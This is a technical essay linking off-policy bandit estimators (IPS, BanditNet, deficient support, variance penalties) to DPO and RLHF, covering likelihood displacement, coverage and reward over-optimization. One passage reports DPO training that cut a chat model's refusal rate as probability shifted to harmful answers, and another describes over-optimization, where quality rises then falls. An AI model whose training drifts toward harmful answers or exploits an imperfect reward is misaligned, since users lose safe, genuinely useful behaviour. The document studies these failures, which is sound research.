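∇V_SN = Σ_i Σ_j w_i · w_j · (r_j − r_i) · ∇log π(a_j|x_j) / (Σ_i w_i)²

This formula contains only differences between rewards. DPO also uses differences, but it compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas the formula compares records from different contexts.

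Swaminathan and Joachims tested the idea on labeled datasets that they turned into logs. The logging policy, a weak model trained on 5% of the data, predicted a set of labels for each example. The learner received only the number of those labels that were wrong. They compared their earlier method, POEM, to Norm-POEM. POEM combines capped IPS with a variance penalty, and Norm-POEM replaces capped IPS with the self-normalized estimate. They also shifted the losses to be all positive or all negative. The table gives averages over ten runs on two of their four datasets, TMC with 22 possible labels and LYRL with 4.

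| Method and sign of the losses | TMC, average weight | TMC, wrong labels | LYRL, average weight | LYRL, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POEM, positive | 0.000 | 17.305 | 0.175 | 2.399 |
| POEM, negative | 2.802 | 2.152 | 1.230 | 0.914 |
| Norm-POEM, positive | 0.941 | 2.079 | 0.945 | 0.799 |
| Norm-POEM, negative | 0.938 | 2.072 | 0.945 | 0.799 |

The logging policy averaged 3.442 wrong labels on TMC and 1.459 on LYRL. With positive losses, POEM avoided the logged choices completely on TMC and did worse than random guessing. Negative losses hurt it much less, presumably because copying a mediocre policy does less harm than avoiding all its choices. Norm-POEM gave nearly the same results with either sign. It still needed the variance penalty, because without it the self-normalized method averaged 3.609 wrong labels on TMC, slightly more than the logging policy.

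### BanditNet's reward shift

Neural networks train on small batches of records, and this is awkward for a ratio of two sums, because the contribution of each record depends on all the others. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, solved this with a method called BanditNet. Suppose we knew the average weight S of the policy with the best self-normalized estimate. Among policies with that average weight, the denominator is fixed, so it would be enough to maximize plain IPS subject to the constraint. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for such constraints, moves the constraint into the objective, which becomes IPS with a shifted reward:

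V_λ(π) = (1/n) · Σ_i w_i · (r_i − λ)

S is unknown in practice, so BanditNet trains one policy for each of several values of λ, computes each policy's average weight afterwards, and keeps the policy with the best self-normalized estimate. In the example with four users, λ = 1 makes every shifted reward zero, so neither copying the logged actions nor avoiding them improves the objective.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A hand-coded logging policy guessed each image's class and was wrong about 49% of the time. The log recorded only whether each guess was right. A standard image network trained this way had an error rate of 13% with the smallest log and 8.2% with the largest, which is about as good as the same network trained on the true labels.

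Joachims and colleagues gave a wrong guess a loss of 1 and a right guess a loss of 0, and got the best results by subtracting between 0.8 and 1.0 from both losses. Subtracting 0.9 is the same as giving a right guess a reward of 0.9 and a wrong one a reward of −0.1. With no shift, the network did worse than the logging policy, as one would expect, because right guesses then contribute nothing and training only pushes down the probability of wrong ones.

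Researchers disagree about why shifts help. In reinforcement learning, people subtract a baseline, often the policy's own average reward, from the reward to make gradients less noisy. Joachims and colleagues tried the equivalent for their losses, which was between 0.08 and 0.13 and far outside the useful range, and they doubt that noisy gradients are the main issue. Gupta and colleagues derive a formula for the shift that minimizes the gradient's variance and report much faster convergence in simulated recommendation. They also show that several corrections, including self-normalization and a constant reward model, are equivalent to such a shift when used for learning. With unlimited data every constant would lead to the same policy, so the disagreement is about finite logs. In their paper on imitation-regularized learning, Ma and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the successful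 shifts leave the rewards almost entirely nonnegative, which makes the objective conservative and keeps the policy close to the log.

### Machine translation before DPO

Language generation ran into this problem years before DPO. A commercial translation service normally shows users only its most probable translation, so its log has no randomness and no useful propensities. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, asked whether a system could still learn from such a log. Their simplest objective treats every propensity as 1:

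V_DPM(π) = (1/n) · Σ_i r_i · π(a_i|x_i)

DPM stands for deterministic propensity matching. With positive rewards, the objective is highest when every logged translation has probability 1, including the bad ones. Their first repair is self-normalization:

V_DPM+R(π) = Σ_i r_i · π(a_i|x_i) / Σ_i π(a_i|x_i)

Raising the probability of a bad translation now takes weight away from good ones. But the companion paper *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that a second fault remains. Suppose four logged translations, each of a different sentence, have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The self-normalized estimate reaches its maximum of 1 for any policy that gives the fourth translation zero probability and at least one of the others nonzero probability. Yet 0.9 may have been the best reward available for the fourth sentence. The objective also doesn't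 limit where the freed probability goes, so it could go to translations worse than the logged one.

The second repair deals with this by adding a reward model q(x,a), which estimates a reward for translations that are not in the log:

V_DC(π) = (1/n) · Σ_i [ (r_i − c · q(x_i,a_i)) · π̄(a_i|x_i) + c · Σ_a q(x_i,a) · π(a|x_i) ]

Here π̄ is the policy's probability of the logged translation divided by the average of that probability over the log. The last sum runs over the possible translations, so probability that leaves a logged translation has to move to translations that the reward model rates highly. The constant c is either 1 or Cov(r,q)/Var(q), the value that minimizes the variance.

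Lawrence and colleagues simulated user feedback with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. They adapted one system from German parliamentary, web and news text to TED talks, and another from French parliamentary text to news. The last column shows a system tuned directly on human translations.

| Test set and logging | Starting BLEU | Self-normalized | With reward model, c = 1 | With reward model, tuned c | Tuned on human translations |
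|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks, most probable translation | 22.76 | +0.67 | +1.41 | +2.02 | 25.58 |
| News, most probable translation | 25.27 | +0.94 | +1.05 | +1.13 | 28.08 |
| TED talks, random translation | 22.76 | +0.58 | +2.04 | +2.09 | 25.58 |

Random logging was hardly better than always showing the most probable translation. The proposed explanation is that the input sentences supply the variety, since the same phrase is translated differently in different contexts. The reward model helped even though it was poor at scoring individual sentences, with a typical error of 15 BLEU points on the TED data. These systems had only 12 or 14 adjustable features, too few to memorize individual logged translations, so the results provide little evidence about how badly a large network would overfit. The experiments also did not include the plain DPM objective.

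### What the DPO loss leaves free

DPO avoids the original form of propensity overfitting because its loss depends only on reward differences within a prompt. Adding a constant to the rewards leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, whereas self-normalized IPS only cancels a constant that is the same for the whole log. Doubling the probability of both responses in a pair also leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so a model does not lower its loss by copying all the logged responses.

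Halving the probabilities of both responses also leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose a preferred response starts with probability 0.02 and a rejected one with 0.01, and training changes these to 0.01 and 0.0001. With β = 0.1, the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.52. But training has also halved the preferred response's probability and moved about 2% of the model's probability to responses that nobody has compared, which is called likelihood displacement.

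Of the problems described in the older literature, the second fault that Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler found is the closest to displacement. The self-normalized IPS estimate doesn't change when the probabilities of all logged actions shrink by the same factor, and the DPO loss doesn't change when the probabilities of both responses in a pair do. In both cases, the correction that removes the arbitrary constant also removes control over the total. Propensity overfitting in the strict sense is different because a wrong total improves the estimate. The DPO loss doesn't depend on the total, so something else has to push the total down.

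### Why preferred responses fall

Each DPO step pushes toward a higher probability for the preferred response, so it is odd that this probability should fall. The reason is that the same step also pushes the rejected response down, and the two share parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(a_w|x) and log π(a_l|x). After a small step on one pair, the change in the preferred response's log probability is proportional to

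‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

It is negative when the overlap between the two gradients is larger than the squared length of the first.

A small made-up model shows how this can happen. It scores three possible answers to a question on two features, negativity and emphasis. "No" has features (1, 0), "Never" has (2, 1) and "Yes" has (−2, 0), and all three start with probability 1/3. We train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The features of "No" minus those of "Never" are (−1, −1), so training reduces the weights on both negativity and emphasis. If each weight falls by 0.5, "Never" drops to 6%, but "No" also drops to 17% and "Yes" rises to 77%. The model has learned to be less negative, which is consistent with the label but not what the labeler meant.

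Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in real models. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, which introduced the term likelihood displacement, they report that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They trace the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, and they give a score for finding such pairs. Removing the pairs with the highest scores largely prevented the loss of refusals, which is good evidence for their explanation because it is an intervention.

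*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that the DPO loss can fall while preferred responses become less likely, and reported this happening when language models were fine-tuned on common datasets. The problem was worst when the two responses differed by only a few edits, such as one changed number in a worked solution. The paper's remedy adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. Both papers point to similarity between the two responses, but *Smaug* measures it in the text and the other paper measures it inside the model. These measures can differ, since "No" and "Never" are different words with much the same meaning.

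Ma and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on gradient imbalance. They argue that DPO changes the probabilities of rejected responses too much relative to preferred ones, which raises the probabilities of responses outside the data. In their simulation with 100 possible responses, DPO moved the model far from both its usual responses and the best ones when the training pairs came from a uniform distribution. When the pairs came from the model itself, DPO and PPO behaved similarly.

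I don't think this can be the main cause of falling preferred responses, for a reason that lies in their own assumptions.

If the scores of different responses depend on nearly separate parameters, a DPO step moves the two scores in a pair by equal amounts in opposite directions. The step therefore always makes the pair's preferred response more likely. Steps on other pairs for the same prompt can still lower that response's probability, but a step on its own pair can lower it only if the responses share parameters.

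More data would not necessarily fix this. Propensity overfitting disappears in a large enough log, but *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO can do worse than RLHF even with unlimited data when the policy is not flexible enough to represent the best solution. This result concerns the policy's value rather than displacement, but both problems arise because the model can't adjust the probability of each response independently.

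### When a fall is harmless

The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response can fall even when DPO finds the policy it should, so displacement is not in itself a failure. In the example with responses A, B and C, the best policy at β = 0.1 raises the probability of C from 5% to 66%. Most informative pairs compare A with B, and both of their probabilities must fall as C's rises. Averaged over the informative pairs, the log probability of the preferred response falls by 0.47 and that of the rejected one by 0.66.

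There is a general reason for this. If the logging policy μ is also the reference policy, the average log weight of its responses is −KL(μ ‖ π), which is never positive. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log probability of fresh responses from the old model. A rise on the training responses would, if anything, suggest memorization. The harmless case differs from the refusal experiment in where the probability went, and we can't determine that from the logged pairs without also sampling from the new model.

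The average weight, the diagnostic used for recommenders, is in principle better than the average log weight. In the three-response example, the average weight is exactly 1 at the optimum, while the average log weight is −0.96. The average has to include both responses of every pair, because the preferred ones alone are not a fair sample of the logging policy's responses. For image labels, the check was precise enough that Joachims and colleagues could treat any average outside 0.974 to 1.026 as suspicious.

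For long responses it is much less useful. Suppose again that the log ratios of the tokens are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the policy is perfectly sound, so that the true average weight is 1. In half of all samples of 1,000 responses, no single weight is above a certain limit, and the expected average weight in those samples depends heavily on length:

| Tokens per response | Expected average weight in the half of samples with the smallest maximum weight |
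|---|---|
| 200 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 |

The missing weight belongs to rare responses that most samples don't contain, so an average of 0.1 doesn't prove that DPO has lowered the probability of the logged responses. A fairer test would compare the training responses with fresh responses that the logging policy gives to the same prompts, since the heavy tails affect both.

### Single ratings and group baselines

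Methods that train on single responses rated good or bad, without pairs, can bring the original fault back. The simplest version maximizes the average of r_i · log π(a_i|x_i). If all the rewards are 1, this is supervised fine-tuning on the whole log. If they are all −1, the objective grows without limit as the logged responses become less likely, which is worse than IPS, where avoiding the logged responses scores at most 0. The paper on imitation-regularized learning by Ma and colleagues deliberately uses this dependence on the constant added to the rewards. Adding a positive constant to every reward is the same as adding a term for imitating the log, and the size of the constant sets the term's strength.

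Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a milder case. It compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point and passes the difference through a logistic function, so the push on any one response eventually fades. But the reference point estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not how good a typical response is. If raters become stricter and label every mediocre response bad instead of good, KTO pushes the probabilities of those responses down instead of up, even though labels from paired comparisons wouldn't change.

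Group baselines remove the constant again. From the reward of each response to a prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average. If all the responses earn 1, all the differences are zero and nothing changes. For G responses with gradients g_i = ∇log π(a_i|x), and leaving aside GRPO's other scaling and clipping, the update is

Σ_i (r_i − r̄) · g_i = (1/(2G)) · Σ_i Σ_j (r_i − r_j) · (g_i − g_j)

where r̄ is the average reward in the group. The right-hand side has the same form as a DPO gradient, summed over all pairs in the group and weighted by the difference in reward. So a group baseline acts like BanditNet's shift with a separate λ for every prompt, and a single step can also lower a good response that resembles a bad one.

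Fresh sampling protects online training. If probability moves to a harmful answer, the policy soon samples that answer in a group, and the answer gets a low reward if the reward model detects the harm. Subtracting a baseline is also safe in online training, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero.

With stored responses and no importance weights, that average isn't zero, so subtracting a baseline changes the objective. In the three-response example, subtracting the logging policy's average reward of 0.545 leaves A with a reward of −0.045, B with 0.055 and C with 0.355. In online training, the model samples A less often as A's probability falls, so fewer updates lower it further. In a fixed log, A still makes up 70% of the records however unlikely the model makes it, and the objective keeps improving as A's probability approaches zero.

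## Extrapolation to actions the log does not cover

Importance weights can correct for actions that the logging policy chose rarely, but not for actions it never chose. Suppose the site with three items stops showing C, and shows A to 75% of visitors and B to 25%. A policy that always shows C now has a weight of zero on every record, so its IPS estimate is 0, although it would earn 0.9. The expected estimate for the equal-shares policy is 0.367, but its true value is 0.667. Logging more visits doesn't correct either estimate, because C is never shown.

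This problem is called deficient support. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the bias equals the reward the new policy would earn from the missing actions, with the sign reversed:

E[V_IPS(π)] − V(π) = −Σ_{a: μ(a|x)=0} π(a|x) · r(x,a)

They consider deficient support common in practice. Large catalogues contain many items that a recommender never shows, and companies avoid showing items they expect people to dislike.

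IPS in effect gives every missing action a reward of zero, so its behavior depends on where zero lies in the range of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest possible reward, and training settles on B, which earns 0.3 less per visit than C. If the site subtracts 1 from every reward, zero becomes the highest possible reward, and training settles on C. C is the right choice here, but training would choose it even if it were the worst item in the catalogue.

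A single bad candidate policy can mislead training. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on actions that are missing from the log and earn −1, IPS leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and values both policies at −0.1, even with unlimited data.

### Restricting actions, filling in rewards, restricting policies

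Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The most direct one forbids every action that the logging policy never takes and rescales the remaining probabilities. The equal-shares policy would then split its choices between A and B. IPS is unbiased for such policies, but they can never choose C, even if visitors to similar pages loved it. The system also has to compute the old policy's probabilities for every new visit and, after several rounds of retraining, those of every earlier policy in the chain.

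Another remedy fills in a reward r̂ for each missing action:

V(π) ≈ V_IPS(π) + average over contexts of Σ_{a: μ(a|x)=0} π(a|x) · r̂(x,a)

The bias is now the error in r̂ on the missing actions, averaged under the new policy. A cautious choice is to set r̂ to the lowest possible reward, which IPS does implicitly when that reward is zero. The alternative is to fit a regression model to the logged rewards and rely on it to extrapolate to those actions.

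The last remedy keeps all the actions but limits the total probability that a policy may put on those missing from the log. This total is easy to estimate because it equals 1 minus the expected average weight in the log. For the equal-shares policy, the average weight is 0.75 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.67, and the remaining 0.33 is the probability of C. Enforcing the limit amounts to subtracting a constant from every reward, as BanditNet does, so the same shift guards against both propensity overfitting and deficient support.

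Sachdeva and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and a credit-card fraud dataset, converted into logs, rather than on data from a real recommender. They created the gaps by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. Filling in missing rewards with regression estimates tended to work better than filling in the lowest reward. The best results on both datasets came from restricting the policies and from the doubly robust estimator, which combines a reward model with importance weights on the model's errors.

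The reward models were good on these datasets, but when Sachdeva and colleagues withheld input features from them, every method that relied on a reward model got much worse. Policy restriction was unaffected. When the shift was chosen without a reward model, policy restriction scored 88.4% on CIFAR-10 with 43% of the actions missing and 84.7% with 81% missing. (They label these figures error rates, but the figures are highest for the best possible choice of shift, so they must be accuracies.) They recommend this method, though ten image classes are an easy test for a method that may have to handle catalogues with millions of items.

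### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

A language model gives every response some positive probability, so its support is never deficient in the strict sense. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion will be missing from any real dataset. The coverage coefficient C(π) measures this problem on a continuous scale. It is the new policy's average importance weight over its own actions, averaged over contexts if there are several. In the original three-item log, the coefficient is 9.0 for the KL-regularized solution at β = 0.1 and 20 for always showing item C. If the log never shows item C, the coefficient is infinite for any policy that does.

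The coefficient also limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let e(a) be the error for action a. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

Σ_a π(a|x) · |e(a)| ≤ √( C(π) · Σ_a μ(a|x) · e(a)² )

If the root-mean-square error on the log is 0.05, the average error for the policy that always shows C can be as large as 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. This happens when all the error is on C.

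Theoretical guarantees differ in which policies need a small coefficient. Suppose the catalogue also contains an item D, which earns 0.1 on average and appears once in 1,000 visits. If the visitor who sees it clicks, D's average reward in the log is 1.0, and a learner that picks the item with the highest average will choose D, even if the log has good data on C. A guarantee for such a learner needs all-policy coverage, meaning a small coefficient for every policy it might choose.

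Lower-bound methods are pessimistic, meaning that they mark down actions with little data, such as D. A pessimistic learner needs only single-policy coverage. It is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the log covers well, however poorly the log covers the others. Nobody can test whether a log covers the best policy, as Sachdeva and colleagues object, but the learner can still nearly match the best of the policies that are covered.

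All-policy coverage is unattainable for language models. If a response has 200 tokens and the logging policy assigns each token a probability of 0.1, a policy that always produces that response has a coverage coefficient of 10^200.

### How preference training extrapolates

A DPO step on one pair changes the network's parameters, which also changes the probability of every other response. For responses that nobody compared, the change depends on how the network generalizes, because the pairs don't determine it.

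Suppose a model chooses among a short, a medium and a long answer, each with probability 1/3, and training can shift the logits only in proportion to length. Every pair in the data compares the short answer with the medium one, and labelers choose the medium one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. At β = 0.1, DPO gives the short answer a probability of 9%, the medium one 24% and the long one 67%. The model now mostly gives the long answer, which no labeler has judged. This policy is right if another step in length adds another 0.1 to the reward and bad if labelers would find the long answer padded, and the data are consistent with both possibilities.

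Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use an example of this form to argue that the fall in the probability of both logged responses can be desirable. They also ran a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50, which did not include the best response. DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the best response's probability while lowering that of the preferred responses in the data.

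In another simulation, the 500 responses shared no features and the preference pairs covered only half of them. DPO increased the average probability of the uncovered half, even though the pairs gave no information about their rewards. If each response has its own score, a plain gradient step raises the score of one covered response and lowers that of another by the same amount. If all scores start equal, such steps can only reduce the total probability of the uncovered responses. The increase must therefore come from the optimizer or from how the policy was parametrized.

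Extrapolation from length also occurs in real models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how well the length of a response predicts its implicit reward. Length predicted the reward much better in a 1-billion-parameter model than in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and better when the penalty kept the model close to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited room to change relies on the simplest features that fit the labels.

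### What DPO's loss permits and RLHF's penalty forbids

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a counterexample with three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The only pair in the data prefers the first response to the second. If the trained policy gives them probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

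log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimizes it, even though the policy mostly gives a response that the reference policy never gives and nobody has judged. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its KL divergence from the reference policy would be infinite. Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy RLHF can reach from the same pairs minimizes the DPO loss, so DPO allows all of RLHF's solutions and some that RLHF can't reach.

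The counterexample relies heavily on the reference policy giving the third response a probability of zero. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) defines the DPO loss as infinite for any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives, which would rule the counterexample out. If the reference policy instead gives the third response a probability of 0.001, the DPO loss still permits the policy with 0.9 on that response, but RLHF's result now depends on the reward model. If the reward model wrongly gives the three responses rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1, RLHF gives the third a probability of 23% at β = 0.1 and 0.4% at β = 0.5.

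Song and colleagues object that such constructions allow DPO's reward errors to be arbitrarily large. They also object that the constructions assume labelers always agree, which is possible under the Bradley-Terry model only if rewards are unbounded. The second objection is weaker for real preference datasets, where a prompt often has only one pair, so a certain preference looks the same as a slight one.

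Their own result does not rely on either assumption. They suppose that DPO's implicit reward, corrected for the constant log Z(x), has a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference policy's responses. For example, the reference policy might cover only two of three responses, with the implicit reward too low by √ε for both. Each of their probabilities is then exp(−√ε/β) times what it should be, and the remainder goes to the third response. With β = 0.1 and a reward error of 0.01, this moves 9.5% of the probability to a response that the reference policy never gives. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

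If π/π_ref is at most C_all for every possible policy and response, DPO's shortfall on that objective is at most proportional to C_all · √ε. Song and colleagues use this maximum ratio instead of the average weight, but coverage plays the same role. They need less coverage for RLHF, as long as the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R. The RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most 2R/β, so the data only has to cover policies within that divergence. This requirement lies between single-policy and all-policy coverage.

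The separation is real, but RLHF's advantage over DPO is limited. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and an RLHF policy can still make a response about 485 million times more likely. Because a limited KL divergence permits such large ratios, Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage isn't enough for RLHF. Chi-squared preference optimization is meant to address this weakness. DPO's value of minus infinity also comes from the KL term. The expected reward itself could fall by at most the 9.5% of probability times the range of rewards.

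To test the role of the penalty, they built Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss, but also samples fresh responses from the current model to estimate the KL divergence and penalize it. The fresh responses need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the reference at the following rates, averaged over three runs:

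| Model | DPO win rate (%) | HyPO win rate (%) | DPO, KL from reference | HyPO, KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

So fresh samples help even without new feedback. HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain all of RLHF's advantage.

### Measurements up to 2024

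Researchers first measured over-optimization in methods with a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labelers and trained a second reward model on its labels. They tracked the gold-standard score as they optimized against the second model. The score followed smooth curves whose coefficients varied predictably with the second model's size.

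DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues found much the same pattern. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss), using seven values of β. As the models moved away from the reference policy, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve that Gao and colleagues had used fitted well:

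win rate ≈ d · (k₁ − k₂ · log d)

The constants k₁ and k₂ come from the fit. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these data don't establish the exact form.

With weak penalties, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse, before they had seen any pair twice. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was a good predictor of the win rate, so a developer who watches only these numbers could miss the decline.

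Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared offline and online training directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) and found that online methods clearly did better. Models trained offline were better at telling which response of a pair was preferred but worse at writing responses than models trained online. They concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could by itself convincingly explain the gap. This is in tension with the explanation by Song and colleagues but does not refute it, since no practical dataset comes close to all-policy coverage.

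Xu and colleagues tested several changes to the data by training Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety and helpfulness, and scoring the results with separate evaluation models. Helpfulness is measured relative to a published model, and higher is better.

| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from a general SFT model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses from the dataset | 71.8 | −1.62 |
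| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on fresh responses labeled by a reward model | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5 | 1.69 |

Training on fresh responses made DPO as safe as PPO, and choosing better pairs made it nearly as safe, but neither change matched PPO on both measures. The gap between DPO and PPO was larger on competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter code model solved 15.2% of them after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. It solved none after DPO on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and only 3.2% after iterative DPO. PPO had an ideal reward here because it could run test cases on every new program, but iterative DPO also used test cases to label its programs.

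### Data quality and model capacity in later work

The advantage of fresh samples depends on what the model can already write. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on pairs from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, with training on pairs that each model had written itself. A reward model chose the winner and loser in both cases. The stronger model's pairs worked better for a Mistral 7B model that had received only SFT, while the models' own pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already received extensive post-training.

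InCo-DPO combines the two sources within a single response. The stronger model writes the first few tokens, and the model in training writes the rest. In one case, the model in training refused to answer when writing alone, but produced a detailed account when given the opening "A few years ago". The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Gemma-2-9B-it (%) |
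|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 46.9 | 65.8 |
| The model itself | 48.1 | 68.4 |
| InCo-DPO | 50.6 | 71.9 |

Openings of 2 to 10 tokens worked best for Gemma. Longer ones moved the responses further from what the model would write, and the benefit shrank. The gains are modest, and Wang and colleagues tuned the opening length for their method. With another strong model, Athene-70B, as the source, Gemma's win rate fell to 57.2% when it trained only on Athene's pairs but was 70.1% with InCo-DPO. A few borrowed tokens can apparently lead a model to good responses that it would rarely start on its own.

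Not every gap between DPO and RLHF comes from coverage. Shi and colleagues compare the methods with unlimited data, when the reward model or the policy may be unable to represent the correct answer:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both find it | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may do better |

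When only the policy is limited, online DPO can't always close the gap with RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to mimic the RLHF objective. When the reward model and the policy have matching limitations, RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both. Fresh samples therefore help choose where an imperfect model makes its errors, but they can't make up for every limitation of the policy.

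Shi and colleagues find that a separate reward model has another advantage when data is limited. If the reward depends on only k of d features and there are n preference pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model restricted to a few features can achieve about k · log(d)/n. With 1,000 features, 5 of them relevant, and 10,000 pairs, the errors are 0.1 and 0.0035, ignoring constants. This advantage requires fitting the reward model to be sparse, and both figures assume that the models can represent the truth.

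### Fresh samples as exploration

A recommender can fill the gaps in its log by exploring (occasionally showing items whose rewards are unknown). If the site shows C to 1% of visitors, 1,000 visits yield about ten records of C, and IPS is unbiased again. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) combines such new interactions with an existing log.

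Sampling from the current language model is the closest counterpart to showing C to visitors, but the comparison is exact only if the new responses get new judgments. HyPO's fresh samples limit drift without adding information about quality. A reward model trained on old pairs can score new responses, but its scores are also extrapolations. New human labels, or the results of running a program on test cases, do add information about quality, as the reactions of visitors who saw C did.

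The other difference is in how the system picks what to try. A recommender can reserve a share of its traffic for each neglected item, but no model can do this for every possible response. Online DPO simply samples from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration. They prove that it can fail with only two actions. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for up to

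½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. This is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

Suppose the better action earns 1, the other earns 0, and the reference policy picks the better one once in a million times. Almost every pair then consists of the worse action twice. The two implicit rewards in such a pair are equal whatever the policy, so the loss is constant, its gradient is zero, and training that starts at the reference policy stays there. After 100,000 rounds with two samples each, the chance that the better action has never appeared is still 82%. At β = 0.01, the best policy would choose it almost always and score 0.86 on the KL-regularized objective, while the reference policy scores almost zero. At β = 0.1, the penalty is so strong that even the best policy would choose the better action only about 2% of the time, so discovering it would improve the objective little.

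Xie and colleagues' method, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds a term to the online DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. That probability shifts to less familiar responses, which the model then samples and labelers judge. Each new round of labels can correct the model if those responses are poor, whereas the same shift offline would be likelihood displacement with no such check. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

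## Penalties for leaving the logging or reference policy

Without new feedback, a learner that moves away from the old policy can't check whether the move was an improvement. Three papers on recommenders therefore advise staying close to the logging policy, though they derive this advice in different ways. The KL term in RLHF and DPO similarly discourages moving away from the reference policy, but it measures closeness differently, and language model developers also use it for a purpose that doesn't arise in recommenders.

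### Penalizing the variance of the estimate

IPS estimates some policies' values much more precisely than others', so a learner that picks the highest estimate will often pick a policy that was merely lucky. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rank policies by a lower confidence bound, a principle they call counterfactual risk minimization (CRM). Write u_i = r_i · min(w_i, M) for the weighted reward of record i with a cap of M, and ū for the average of these. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the log has at least 16 records, then with probability at least 1 − γ, every policy in the class satisfies

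V(π) ≥ ū − √( 18 · Var(u) · Q / n ) − 15 · M · Q / (n − 1)

Here Var(u) is the sample variance of the weighted rewards. Q depends on γ and grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable policies in the class. The last term is the same for every policy, so the learner can ignore it and maximize

ū − λ · √( Var(u) / n )

with λ chosen on held-out records. In the three-item example with 1,000 visits and λ = 3, always showing C scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.131 = 0.51 on average, and the equal-shares policy scores 0.67 − 3 × 0.044 = 0.54. The penalty reverses their order. With 100,000 visits the standard errors are ten times smaller, and always showing C wins by 0.86 to 0.65.

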